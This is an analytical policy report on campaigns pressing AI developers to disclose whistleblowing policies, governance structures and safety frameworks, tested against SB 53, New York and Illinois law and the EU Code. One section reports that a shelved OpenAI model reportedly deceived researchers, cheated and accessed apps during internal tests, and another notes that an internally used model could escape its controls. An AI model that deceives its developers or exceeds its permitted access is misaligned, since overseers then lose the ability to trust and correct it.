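Campaigners have also asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to flag risks, has pressed for this and helped the institute with its scoring. The institute argues that a private policy can hide restrictive terms, and that outsiders can't judge a reporting system they can't read. It also points out that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens are open about their internal whistleblowing systems, and that large companies like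 these publish yearly statistics. An AI developer would therefore struggle to argue that publication is impractical.

The institute sorts companies by how much they publish: nothing, fragments of the policy, or the full policy. It ranks companies higher if they let outsiders read every internal rule the policy refers to, or if they report outcomes, such as the number and topics of reports, the follow-up, and how far staff trust the system. The request for outcomes is the closest any of these campaigns comes to asking a company for a regular account of events. None of the nine companies scored any points for tracking these outcomes.

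By June 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. Anthropic told the institute that it also has an unpublished internal policy on violations of law and company rules generally. If a campaign asks Anthropic to "publish its whistleblowing policy", the company could therefore answer that it already has. Google and Meta publish codes of conduct that describe how to report concerns, but not their full policies. The institute asked Meta why its policy was private, and Meta gave no reason, replying only that all its personnel could read the policy and that the code of conduct contained a summary.

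| Company | Full policy published? | Quality score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 |
| Google | No | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 |
| Meta | No | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | No | 0.5 |
| Mistral | No | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 |

Google has no public policy but scores higher than OpenAI because the institute gave it credit for its survey answers. The institute also gave no points where it had no information, so a zero may mean that a company has no protection for its staff or that it has disclosed none. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which company is safest for reporting a problem.

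It is hard to say how much campaigning contributed to companies' decisions to publish these policies. OpenAI had published its policy by October 2024, four months after the employees' letter and in the same year as the row over its exit agreements, so public pressure is a likely cause. Anthropic posted an updated version of its own policy in 2026 to match a new edition of its safety framework. By then, the EU's Code of Practice listed publishing such a policy as an example of a healthy risk culture, which gave signatories such as Anthropic another reason to publish.

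The institute's survey has probably revealed the most new information. It contains 16 questions on whistleblowing, and the institute publishes the answers in full. Much of what outsiders know about the private policies at Google and Meta comes from those companies' answers. But companies can stop answering. xAI described its protections for the winter 2025 edition but sent nothing for the summer 2026 one, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond either.

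### Who controls OpenAI

The largest campaign on governance opposed OpenAI's plan to free its business from nonprofit control. In April 2025, critics published *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to demand answers from OpenAI and to stop the restructuring so that the nonprofit stayed in charge.

Campaigners wanted OpenAI to explain publicly how giving up control would serve its charitable purpose, which it had not done. They also wanted an adequate explanation of why safeguards that Altman praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024.

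The signatories listed six safeguards and tried to work out whether each would survive. They answered with a plain "no" for only two, the priority of the mission over profit and the directors' legal duty to the public. They put "rumored no" for the cap on investors' profits and "no by default" for ownership of artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). They marked as unknown the promise of a mostly independent board and OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to such a system first. Even specialists who opposed the plan couldn't fully determine what it would do to these safeguards, which made a strong case for disclosure.

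The Future of Life Institute attributes OpenAI's retreat that May to outside pressure. The timing supports this, though the letter was only part of that pressure, and the attorneys general were probably the audience that mattered most. The campaigners got much less information than they wanted. In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain still listed the pledge to help a rival as unknown.

In June two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published The OpenAI Files, a collection of existing evidence about the company's governance, leadership and culture. They used it mainly to argue for higher standards and for change at OpenAI. It is a useful source for anyone drafting a disclosure request, but it is hard to link any particular disclosure by the company to it.

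The clearest demand for disclosure came on August 4, 2025, when more than 100 people and organizations signed an open letter to OpenAI. The organizers were the lead authors of the April letter, the Midas Project and the coalition EyesOnOpenAI. According to the press release from Encode (2025), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Stephen Fry, more than 50 professors and nine former members of OpenAI's team. They complained that OpenAI was making a deal on humanity's behalf "without allowing us to see the contract", as Al-Sibai, in *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*, reported. They put seven questions to the company:

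1. Would it keep a legal duty to put its charitable mission first?
2. Would the nonprofit lose power?
3. Did the nonprofit's directors have potential financial conflicts of interest?
4. Would it keep the caps on investors' profits?
5. Would it commercialize artificial general intelligence?
6. Would it stand by its charter (its mission statement)?
7. Would it release the operating agreement between the nonprofit and the business?

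Only the seventh is a request for a document. It was also the most useful, because the agreement set out the nonprofit's duties and powers, and readers could have used it to check OpenAI's answers to several of the other questions. The first four are about facts as they stood, or as they would stand after the restructuring. The fifth and sixth are about intentions, and a company can answer such a question truthfully and later change its mind. None of the seven is about what the nonprofit's board had done with its power.

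OpenAI completed the restructuring that October and, as far as is publicly known, did not release the operating agreement. The public still got answers to some of the questions, partly because the California Attorney General (2025) published the memorandum containing the conditions he had agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI also announced that the nonprofit would get more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone.

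The August letter may have encouraged the attorneys general to insist on written terms, but they had been examining the deal for months and OpenAI had conceded the main point in May. The campaign probably did more to secure the nonprofit's control than to get any document released. The documents that came out were released because public officials published them or the law required a filing. Campaigners who want a company's documents may do better to write to someone who can compel the company to produce them.

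A campaign today shouldn't repeat the seventh question unchanged, because the restructuring made the operating agreement obsolete. But the agreement's text would still show exactly which powers the nonprofit gave up.

In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in November 2025, after the deal, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had worked on the campaign, called on OpenAI to hire management for its Safety and Security Committee, add independent directors with expertise in AI safety, and "maximise transparency about mission compliance". The first two are governance changes that outsiders could check. The third is a request for disclosure, but it is so broad that OpenAI could answer it with a blog post.

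### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more companies than any of the letters. The summer 2026 edition grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute's staff collect public documents and survey answers and give them to seven outside reviewers. Each reviewer grades the domains that match their expertise, from A+ to F, and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the domain scores to get an overall score.

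| Company | Governance grade | Overall grade and score | Main recommendations on governance | Type of request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ (2.66) | Restore its earlier commitment to pause development | Change |
| OpenAI | C | C (2.28) | End leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group; promise to notify authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold | Change and disclosure |
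| Google DeepMind | C- | C (2.01) | Establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit | Change |
| Meta | D+ | D+ (1.32) | Strengthen whistleblower protections; set up audits of its safety framework | Change |
| Z.ai | F | D- (0.88) | Publish a safety framework and governance structure; adopt and publicize a whistleblower policy | Change and disclosure |
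| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | The same as for Z.ai | Change and disclosure |
| xAI | F | F (0.65) | Tie deployment decisions to its safety framework | Change |
| DeepSeek | F | F (0.47) | The same as for Z.ai | Change and disclosure |
| Mistral | F | F (0.33) | Publish a safety framework and governance structure | Disclosure |

(The institute's own text gives OpenAI a C+ overall in one place. Its score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 that a C+ represents, so the C in the institute's table looks right.)

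Three of the governance grade's four indicators are about whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth is the company's legal structure. Who can stop a launch is covered in a separate domain, safety frameworks, where Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Campaigners would therefore be wrong to cite OpenAI's C for governance as a judgment of its safety committee.

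For companies that publish very little, the grade mostly reflects a lack of evidence. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

That problem affects the institute's advice to Google DeepMind. The reviewers found it "unclear which internal body can halt deployment" there without executives' agreement. The company's framework refers to an "appropriate governance function" without saying which body that is. The institute recommends establishing clear authority, which assumes that none exists. But Google DeepMind may have a body with that power that it hasn't named, in which case disclosure would be enough. It would be sensible to first ask the company to name the body, and to ask for a change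 only if it has none.

The recommendation to OpenAI has stronger evidence because the company's framework describes the override. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the leaders' decision.

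The case for removing the override is that it lets leaders who want to launch a product overrule the people who studied its risks. OpenAI could reply that the final decision should belong to executives who answer to a board, and that the committee already provides a check. Even with a binding veto, employees would still depend on those executives for their jobs, and the executives could appoint people who rarely objected.

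The best evidence on this would be how often OpenAI's leaders have rejected the group's advice, and on what issues. If they have never done so, they would lose little by giving up the power to reject it, but several rejections would make the institute's case much stronger. The index recommends removing that power without asking OpenAI how often anyone has used it.

Companies may also question the index's independence. The institute is a campaigning organization, although it says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. One reviewer, Stuart Russell, endorsed the employees' letter in 2024 and signed the August 2025 letter to OpenAI. Another, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel was a lead author of *Not for Private Gain*. These ties don't make the grades wrong, and the institute publishes the evidence behind the grades so readers can judge them. But it keeps each reviewer's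 grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether these two graded OpenAI more harshly than the others.

There is little sign so far that the grades themselves change how companies are governed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because it published a fuller safety framework, but the institute notes that five companies published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so the deadlines are a more likely cause than the grades. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their commitments to pause. The index's recommendations on the override and on Google DeepMind's decision-making date from July 2026, so the next edition will be the first to record whether either company acted on them.

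### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

The most prominent recent campaign does not ask Anthropic, the company it criticizes, to disclose anything or change any rule. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety and other signatories published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In three sentences, they accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, of using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gather power.

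The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes the signatories as a "rare coalition". They include Nobel and Turing Award winners, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos and is listed prominently in Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026). Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. Soares and Verdon would have trouble agreeing on what Anthropic should do next, so leaving out any demand probably made the coalition possible. But without a demand, Anthropic has nothing to comply with, and nobody can later show that it refused.

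The organizers timed the statement for the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, and addressed it as much to investors as to the company. It had no obvious effect on investors. *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that the offering raised more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatories.

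Anthropic's largest governance disclosure that autumn, the trust agreement, came out because of securities law more than three weeks before the statement, so the statement did not prompt it. The signatories could still turn the accusation that Anthropic quietly weakened its pledges into a request for information by asking who approved the decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause, and whether any director or trustee objected.

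## Testing whether the law already requires what a campaign asks

A campaign can check whether the law already requires what it wants by working through six questions in order:

1. Does the law cover this developer?
2. Does any provision deal with this exact matter?
3. How much detail does the provision require?
4. Who gets to read the result?
5. When do they get it?
6. What can anyone do if the developer doesn't comply?

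An ask is redundant only if the law gives the campaign what it wants on all six. Otherwise, the campaign still has something to ask for, though it is often narrower than the original ask.

### Working through the questions

Whether a law covers a developer can change from year to year. California's SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales first pass $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in January 2027. It also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that the developer controls, or that have the same controlling owner. A lab with no sales can therefore qualify if its parent company has enough revenue, but the revenue of even a large minority investor doesn't count. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The New York State Senate's *An Act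 to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the act's text, also exempts accredited colleges and universities that do academic research.

In Europe, a campaign can't expect Meta, which didn't sign the Code of Practice, to produce the documents the Code describes.

A provision already requires what a campaign asks only if it covers the specific disclosure the campaign wants. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish how it approaches the risks of using its own models internally, but only Cal OES receives its assessments of those risks, in summary form.

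Writing the shortest answer that would comply with the law helps show whether the law requires as much detail as the campaign wants. For example, a transparency report has to summarize the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. "One outside firm tested the model for cyber risks" would probably comply. A campaign that wants to know the firm's name, how many days it had and what it wasn't allowed to test would need to ask for those details.

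The law may require a developer to give a document only to its employees, not to the public or a government agency. Under SB 53, a developer must tell its covered employees about their whistleblower rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending each of them a written notice every year. Nobody outside the company has a right to see the notice.

A law may not be in force yet. New York's and Illinois's take effect in January. A law may also allow developers to disclose information too late for it to be useful. A developer can publish its transparency report when it launches the model, so a campaign that wants outside experts to have the report for two weeks before launch is asking for more than the law requires.

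The remedy matters because some duties carry no penalty, such as a smaller frontier developer's duty to publish a basic transparency report. A public promise from such a company would still be worth having. For this test, a penalty that a public official can seek is enough. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, and almost no ask would be redundant if campaigners had to be able to use the remedy themselves.

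A company may already publish something that no law requires. Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is online, for example, but Anthropic could take it down without breaking any of the three state laws. A campaign would therefore have reason to ask Anthropic to commit to keeping the policy public, but not to ask it to publish the policy.

### Twelve asks

The table below applies the test to twelve asks, using the five answers illustrated earlier with SB 53. "In full" means the public can read the item itself, and "in general terms" means the public can read a description of it. "Filed" means only a government receives it, and "internal" means it must exist but the company can keep it private.

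The table assumes a large frontier developer that has signed the EU's Code, has a model with systemic risk, and is a Delaware corporation whose shares the public can buy. Anthropic fits that description. Where the law covers only part of an ask, the table names that part and gives the answer for it, which slightly overstates what the law requires. The summaries that the Code requires only where necessary don't count as published.

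| Ask | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027 or 2028) | EU | Company or securities law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | In full | In full | In full | Filed | Not required |
| Publish risk assessments at release | In general terms | In general terms | In general terms | Filed | Not required |
| Justify changes to the framework | In full | In full | In full | Filed | Not required |
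| Name who approves a release | In general terms | In general terms | In general terms | Filed | Not required |
| Publish a safety committee's charter or a trust agreement | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | In full, for the trust agreement |
| Say who appoints and removes members | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | In full, for directors and trustees |
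| Report each override of a safety body | Not required | Not required | Not required | Internal | Not required |
| Publish the whistleblowing policy | Internal | Not required | Internal | Not required | Not required |
| Publish an independent audit | Not required | Not required | In full | Not required | Not required |
| Publish internal-use risk assessments | Filed | Filed | Filed | Filed, for models on sale | Not required |
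| Publish the company's constitutional documents | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | In full |
| State safety staffing and resources | Not required | Not required | Not required | Filed, for testing teams | Not required |

Of the 60 answers, 32 are "not required", ten are "in full", nine are "filed", six are "in general terms" and three are "internal". For every ask, at least one of the five laws requires something, but no ask is fully public under more than three of them.

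Only five of the ten "in full" answers apply today, because New York's two and Illinois's three come from duties that haven't started. As of December 2026, a listed company such as Anthropic must publish its framework, its reasons for changing the framework, its constitutional documents, its trust agreement, and the rules for choosing its directors and trustees. For a private company such as OpenAI, the list is limited to the framework, the reasons for changing it, and whatever its certificate of incorporation contains.

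The three state columns differ in only two rows, whistleblowing and audits. This is consistent with Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which describes the three laws as using the same core template. New York left both rows blank deliberately, since earlier drafts of its act covered them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. CSIS found that the outside-evaluation requirement met fierce opposition before legislators removed it. A developer that doesn't want an audit can therefore point to two states that dropped the requirement.

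The EU column has no public answers, but it has six marked "filed", twice as many as the three states combined. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard for risk management well beyond what the industry was doing. The company must write down much of what campaigners want to read, but it is required to show it only to the AI Office.

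Some of the answers are debatable, and the closest call was whether New York's act requires a developer to disclose who approves a release. A developer can hardly describe "in detail" how it handles the review before a release without saying who is responsible for that review. But the person who reviews the tests may not be the person who approves the release, and the act mentions only the review.

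The Code requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk management. A decision to override a safety committee's objection and launch ought to count as one, but a company could record the launch and leave out the objection.

The EU addresses staffing in the Model Report, where the company has to describe the access and other resources it gave its internal testing teams. The AI Office might learn, for example, that six people had three weeks and a certain amount of computing power to test a model for biological risks. Unless it asked, it wouldn't learn how many staff work for the safety committee, or whether the company had halved its safety department since the previous launch.

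The Model Report must also describe how the company has used the model so far, including to develop other models. This gives the AI Office some information about internal use, but only once the model goes on sale, which may be months after the company's researchers began relying on it.

Nine entries in the last column are marked "not required", which is true only as a general rule. A listed company must disclose almost anything, including a dispute over a launch, if it becomes important enough to investors. A campaign can't predict when that will happen, so it should still ask for disclosure.

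### Asking OpenAI for its safety framework

Suppose a campaign asks OpenAI to publish its safety framework. SB 53 covers OpenAI, which has revenue in the billions of dollars and, by Epoch AI's count, at least one model above the computing threshold. Section 22757.12(a) requires the company to publish the whole framework, apart from redactions it has to justify. The framework must appear "clearly and conspicuously" on the company's own website, where anyone can read it. This duty has applied since January 1, 2026, and a company that ignored it could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

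The law matches the ask on every question, so the ask is redundant. OpenAI could reply with a link.

The same letter to Mistral might be well worth sending, because the law may not already require what the campaign wants. The Future of Life Institute's index recommended in July that Mistral publish a safety framework. SB 53 requires this only if Mistral has passed both the computing and revenue thresholds, and an outsider can't easily check either. Mistral signed the EU's Code, but if it has a model with systemic risk, the Code requires it to send the full framework to the AI Office and doesn't guarantee that the public will see any of it. A campaign that sends one letter to nine companies therefore has to check, for each company, whether the law already requires what it is asking for.

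Adding a request for advance notice of changes to the framework, which SB 53 doesn't require, would also rescue the letter to OpenAI.

### Asking a developer to describe its internal governance

A request to "describe your internal governance practices" looks even more redundant than the previous request, because the ninth topic of SB 53's framework uses almost the same words. A developer's lawyers could respond by citing that topic and attaching the relevant page.

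The law covers the developer and seems to have a provision on what the campaign is asking about, but it doesn't require enough detail. In California, a developer could probably comply with something like the vague paragraph quoted earlier, which wouldn't satisfy anyone who wanted to know whether a safety committee can stop a launch.

It partly fails on the provision too if the campaign means by "governance" who controls the company, which the ninth topic generally doesn't reach.

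Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* offers campaigners less support than it seems to. It rates SB 53 "vague" on five of ten principles, including accountability and governance, "partial" on three and "absent" on two, and concludes that the act provides only a "disclosure of intentions". But the governance rating is low because California created no dedicated regulator, not because of how well companies describe their own committees. The conclusion about intentions is only partly right. A framework does mostly set out what a company means to do, but a transparency report has to summarize the results of risk assessments the company has carried out, and a developer that doesn't follow its framework has broken the law.

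Some of this request will become redundant from January 2027, when New York's stricter wording should at least require a developer to say which officer or committee checks that staff follow the framework. The law still won't require the developer to disclose the rules for removing that committee's members. A campaign drafting a letter for the spring should drop only the part that New York covers.

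In the EU, disclosure instead falls short of the campaign's request because it goes to the AI Office rather than the public. A signatory's framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk, so the AI Office can probably read a better answer than anything the company must publish in California.

When a developer replies "we already disclose this," the campaign's quickest response is to name one fact that the developer's framework doesn't contain. For example, if the framework mentions a safety committee, the campaign can ask who can remove its members, which the developer can't answer by quoting the ninth topic.

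### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, soon after launching GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The new model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. In internal tests, it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, among other failings. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

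OpenAI published a safety document for GPT-6 Astra, *Safety overview* (2026), on launch day. It disclosed that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under OpenAI's own framework, and that OpenAI had strengthened its protections as a result.

Suppose a campaign asks OpenAI who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and whether the Safety and Security Committee saw the test results first. SB 53 covers OpenAI, but its transparency report requirement doesn't seem to apply here. A developer owes the report only when it deploys a model, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI ever offered GPT-6.1 Astra to outside users.

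Other parts of SB 53 come close to requiring what the campaign asks. If OpenAI used the model internally and assessed the catastrophic risks of doing so, it should have sent Cal OES a summary of that assessment. The summary would be confidential and would cover the risks but not who acted on them.

The incident rules might have required OpenAI to report the model's behavior. The model reportedly tried to deceive its developer, and some deception counts as a critical safety incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Misleading staff who were using the model for ordinary work, for example, might have qualified. The public accounts place the behavior in internal testing, which makes an incident less likely but doesn't rule one out, because not every internal test is designed to provoke deception. An outsider can't find out whether there was an incident, since the public has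 no right to see incident reports.

SB 53 also restricts what OpenAI can say. OpenAI didn't have to explain the cancellation, but once it chose to, it couldn't make a materially false or misleading statement about how it had followed its framework. A spokesperson who said the safety committee had blocked the model, when the committee had only heard about the cancellation a day later, would probably have broken that rule. A campaign therefore has some reason to trust any answer it gets.

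The other laws add little. New York defines deployment the same way. In Illinois, an auditor could look at a cancelled launch when assessing a developer's internal controls, and the public might read about it in the redacted report, but only for conduct from 2028 onward. OpenAI isn't yet listed, so securities law doesn't require it to publish anything on the subject.

The EU's Code covers the decision OpenAI had to make. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must hold the model back as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. But a decision not to proceed doesn't result in a Model Report.

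The AI Office may still have heard about GPT-6.1 Astra indirectly. The Model Report for GPT-6 Astra should have outlined how OpenAI planned to develop the model over the next six months, which would include a successor planned for the following month, and how future versions might differ in their abilities and tendencies. OpenAI would also have to update the report if what it learned from GPT-6.1 Astra gave it reason to think that its case for GPT-6 Astra no longer held, for instance because the older model showed the same tendency to deceive. Neither the report nor the update would have to name the people who cancelled the launch. The company's record of key decisions might name them, but whether the AI Office can demand that record for a model that never reached the market is part of the dispute over testing.

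So no law makes OpenAI publish an answer, and at most a record has to exist inside the company. The ask isn't redundant anywhere.

Legislators had sensible reasons for tying reports to deployment. The public faces less danger from a model it can't use. Developers also abandon many training runs for routine reasons, and a report on each would make the interesting cases harder to find. Having to explain every cancellation might also lead companies to cancel less often, or to call cancellations delays.

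That last reason is weaker than it looks, because a model used only by a company's own staff can still escape its controls, and SB 53 treats internal use as a source of catastrophic risk. A safety committee's power would also be easiest to see in a cancelled launch. When a committee approves every launch, outsiders can't tell whether it was satisfied or was too weak to stop them. If OpenAI's committee had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra against the wishes of managers who wanted to ship it, that would be better evidence of its power than any description in a framework. OpenAI would have strong reason to publicize such a decision, so its silence is slight evidence that this didn't happen, though the committee's policy of keeping its proceedings confidential could explain the silence just as well.

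### Whether a redundant ask is wasted

The main argument against asking for what the law already requires is that campaigns can make only a few requests. The 2024 employees' letter made four, and the August 2025 letter to OpenAI asked seven questions. If the law already requires one of these, the company can agree to it without doing anything new, announce that it has accepted part of the campaign's program, and look reasonable while refusing the rest. Journalists are unlikely to check which concessions go beyond the law.

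Asking for something the law already requires can also weaken the law. If a campaign requests a document that the company has a legal duty to publish, it suggests that publication is voluntary, when a missing framework is a matter for the Attorney General. A campaign that doesn't seem to know what SB 53 requires will also find it harder to get a meeting about the law's gaps.

People who defend asking developers for what the law already requires usually give three reasons, but two of them apply to requests that aren't redundant. One of these is that the law doesn't cover many developers. The California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might need further legislation. That is a good reason to ask those companies for a framework, but the request isn't redundant, because the law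 doesn't require one from them.

Another argument is that asking for more detail raises the standard for everyone, and the law gives this some support. The first topic SB 53 requires a framework to cover is how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If four or five leading companies named the body that can stop a launch, a sixth would have trouble explaining why its framework didn't treat that as a best practice. Illinois's auditors must also follow best practices, and New York's new office can consider further publication requirements and could cite what companies already publish. The effect is slow, and a company can resist it, since it has to describe only how it approaches best practices and may have a reason for rejecting one. Still, asking for more detail than the law requires isn't redundant.

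The remaining reason, that the law may not last, does apply to redundant asks. According to CSIS, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 before dropping it, and the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting AI funding to states with burdensome rules. If Congress overrides SB 53, the duty to publish a framework ends unless the federal law contains a similar one. A company's separate promise to keep publishing would still stand.

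A company might not keep such a promise, since four of the leading developers have weakened their voluntary commitments to pause. But a company gives up much less by publishing a document than by pausing development, and most of these companies published frameworks before any law required them to. A company that withdrew its framework the month after preemption would also attract attention, especially if it had promised in writing not to.

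To get that benefit, a campaign has to explicitly ask the company to commit to publishing its safety framework in its current detail even if SB 53 is repealed or preempted. The company will then either commit or give a refusal that the campaign can quote. If the campaign only asks the company to publish its framework, it will get a link. The request for a commitment also passes the test, because no law requires a company to promise what it will do once that law no longer applies.

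Scorecards are an exception, because an index that compares nine companies has to ask all of them the same questions, including companies already bound by law to do what a question asks about. Dropping the question about frameworks because California covers the largest developers would hide the difference between them and the rest. The makers of an index can keep the question and give companies little credit for doing what the law requires.

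## Judging what developers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two safety documents, one required by law and one voluntary. The documents cover many of the same risks, so a reader can easily quote the wrong one. A campaign that wants to know who can stop a launch may find the answer only in the voluntary document, which the company can rewrite whenever it likes.

Anthropic published its statutory framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on December 19, 2025, before any other major AI company had explained how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023. OpenAI (2026) released its statutory framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, on May 28, 2026, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as its voluntary policy.

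### Six questions for OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's 20-page *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires. The AI Office should therefore have a fuller version.

A reader can judge how much a framework reveals about governance by checking whether it states which body decides on a release, whether that body can block a release or only advise, who can overrule it, who appoints it, what it sees beforehand, and whether the company reports its decisions. In the table, "silent" means that the OpenAI document gives no answer, though OpenAI may give one elsewhere.

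| Question | Answer in the framework | OpenAI's words |
|---|---|---|
| Which body decides on a release? | Silent. There is a condition for release but no named decision-maker | A model "may be deployed" if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Can it block a release or only advise? | The Safety Advisory Group advises. Silent on whether anyone can block | "informed by recommendations from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group" |
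| Who can overrule it? | Silent | None |
| Who appoints it? | Silent | None |
| What does it see? | Sometimes the opinions of outside experts. Otherwise silent | Experts may "assist the Safety Advisory Group" |
| Does OpenAI report its decisions? | Silent. OpenAI records why it accepted a risk, but doesn't promise to publish that record | "We document a justification" |

OpenAI avoids naming a decision-maker mostly by using the passive voice. It writes that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" without saying who approves it. Anyone short of time can search a framework for sentences like this and ask the company who makes each decision.

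The passage on internal governance is only a few sentences long. OpenAI writes that it maintains governance practices "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws" and to make sure staff carry out the framework. It mentions managing risks over a model's lifetime and holding legal and compliance reviews. This is close to the vague paragraph that would probably pass in California, but on its own it would probably fail New York's stricter test from January.

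Other parts of the framework are firmer. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable without adding safeguards that reduce the risk enough. It will assess the framework at least once a year, and it will present material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and publish them, with reasons, within 30 days. If managers made a material change and never told the committee, OpenAI would violate SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework.

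The committee receives these updates "for oversight", but the framework doesn't require its approval. The Safety Advisory Group, five named officers and the company's executives can propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are needed. The framework doesn't identify who gives final approval. The EU's Code requires a full framework to include this information, so the AI Office should have the answer.

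The framework is more informative about which legal entities are responsible. For EU purposes, OpenAI chose the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU, as the independent body overseeing systemic risk. It could have tried to present the Safety and Security Committee in that role instead. A parent company ordinarily chooses its subsidiary's directors and can replace them, so the Irish board would find it hard to refuse a launch the parent wanted. The framework doesn't name the directors, but Irish company law requires a public register to list them. A campaign could look them up and ask the directors what they saw before GPT-6 Astra went on sale.

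In the United States, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53. The act requires a developer to give whistleblower reports to its officers and directors every quarter, but an LLC doesn't need to have directors. A campaign that wants to know whether the reports reach any of OpenAI's boards should therefore ask about each board by name.

### The reference to Appendix B

OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, for more detail on how it makes deployment decisions. The policy gives OpenAI's leaders the power to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The Future of Life Institute's index recommends removing that power. OpenAI has therefore disclosed more about who can stop a launch than the table shows, but that information is not in the document it wrote for regulators.

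It is unclear whether the reference makes Appendix B legally binding. SB 53 requires the statutory framework to describe internal governance practices, and OpenAI meets that requirement partly by referring readers to the appendix. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The Attorney General could argue that the appendix is part of the framework, and that OpenAI must therefore follow it and justify any material change.

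OpenAI could reply that pointing to "additional detail" is not the same as adopting it. It presents the Frontier Governance Framework as meeting baseline legal requirements and the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which sometimes goes further. This reading is reasonable, and a court might accept it. But if the appendix is outside the statutory framework, that framework contains very little on governance to meet New York's stricter standard. A campaign could ask OpenAI which reading it accepts, and either answer would be useful.

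### What the other frameworks promise

Google, Meta and xAI had also published policies before SB 53 took effect. In December 2025 these were version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, and xAI's Risk Management Framework. METR compared them with the voluntary policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. All five companies gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, and all except xAI gave conditions for halting its development.

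A condition for stopping doesn't identify who decides that it has been met. Meta promised to stop development if "a frontier AI is assessed to have reached" its critical threshold and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Whoever makes that assessment controls whether development stops, and a product manager with that authority could avoid ever stopping by declaring a model just below the threshold. Google DeepMind's phrase "appropriate governance function" doesn't identify the decision-maker either.

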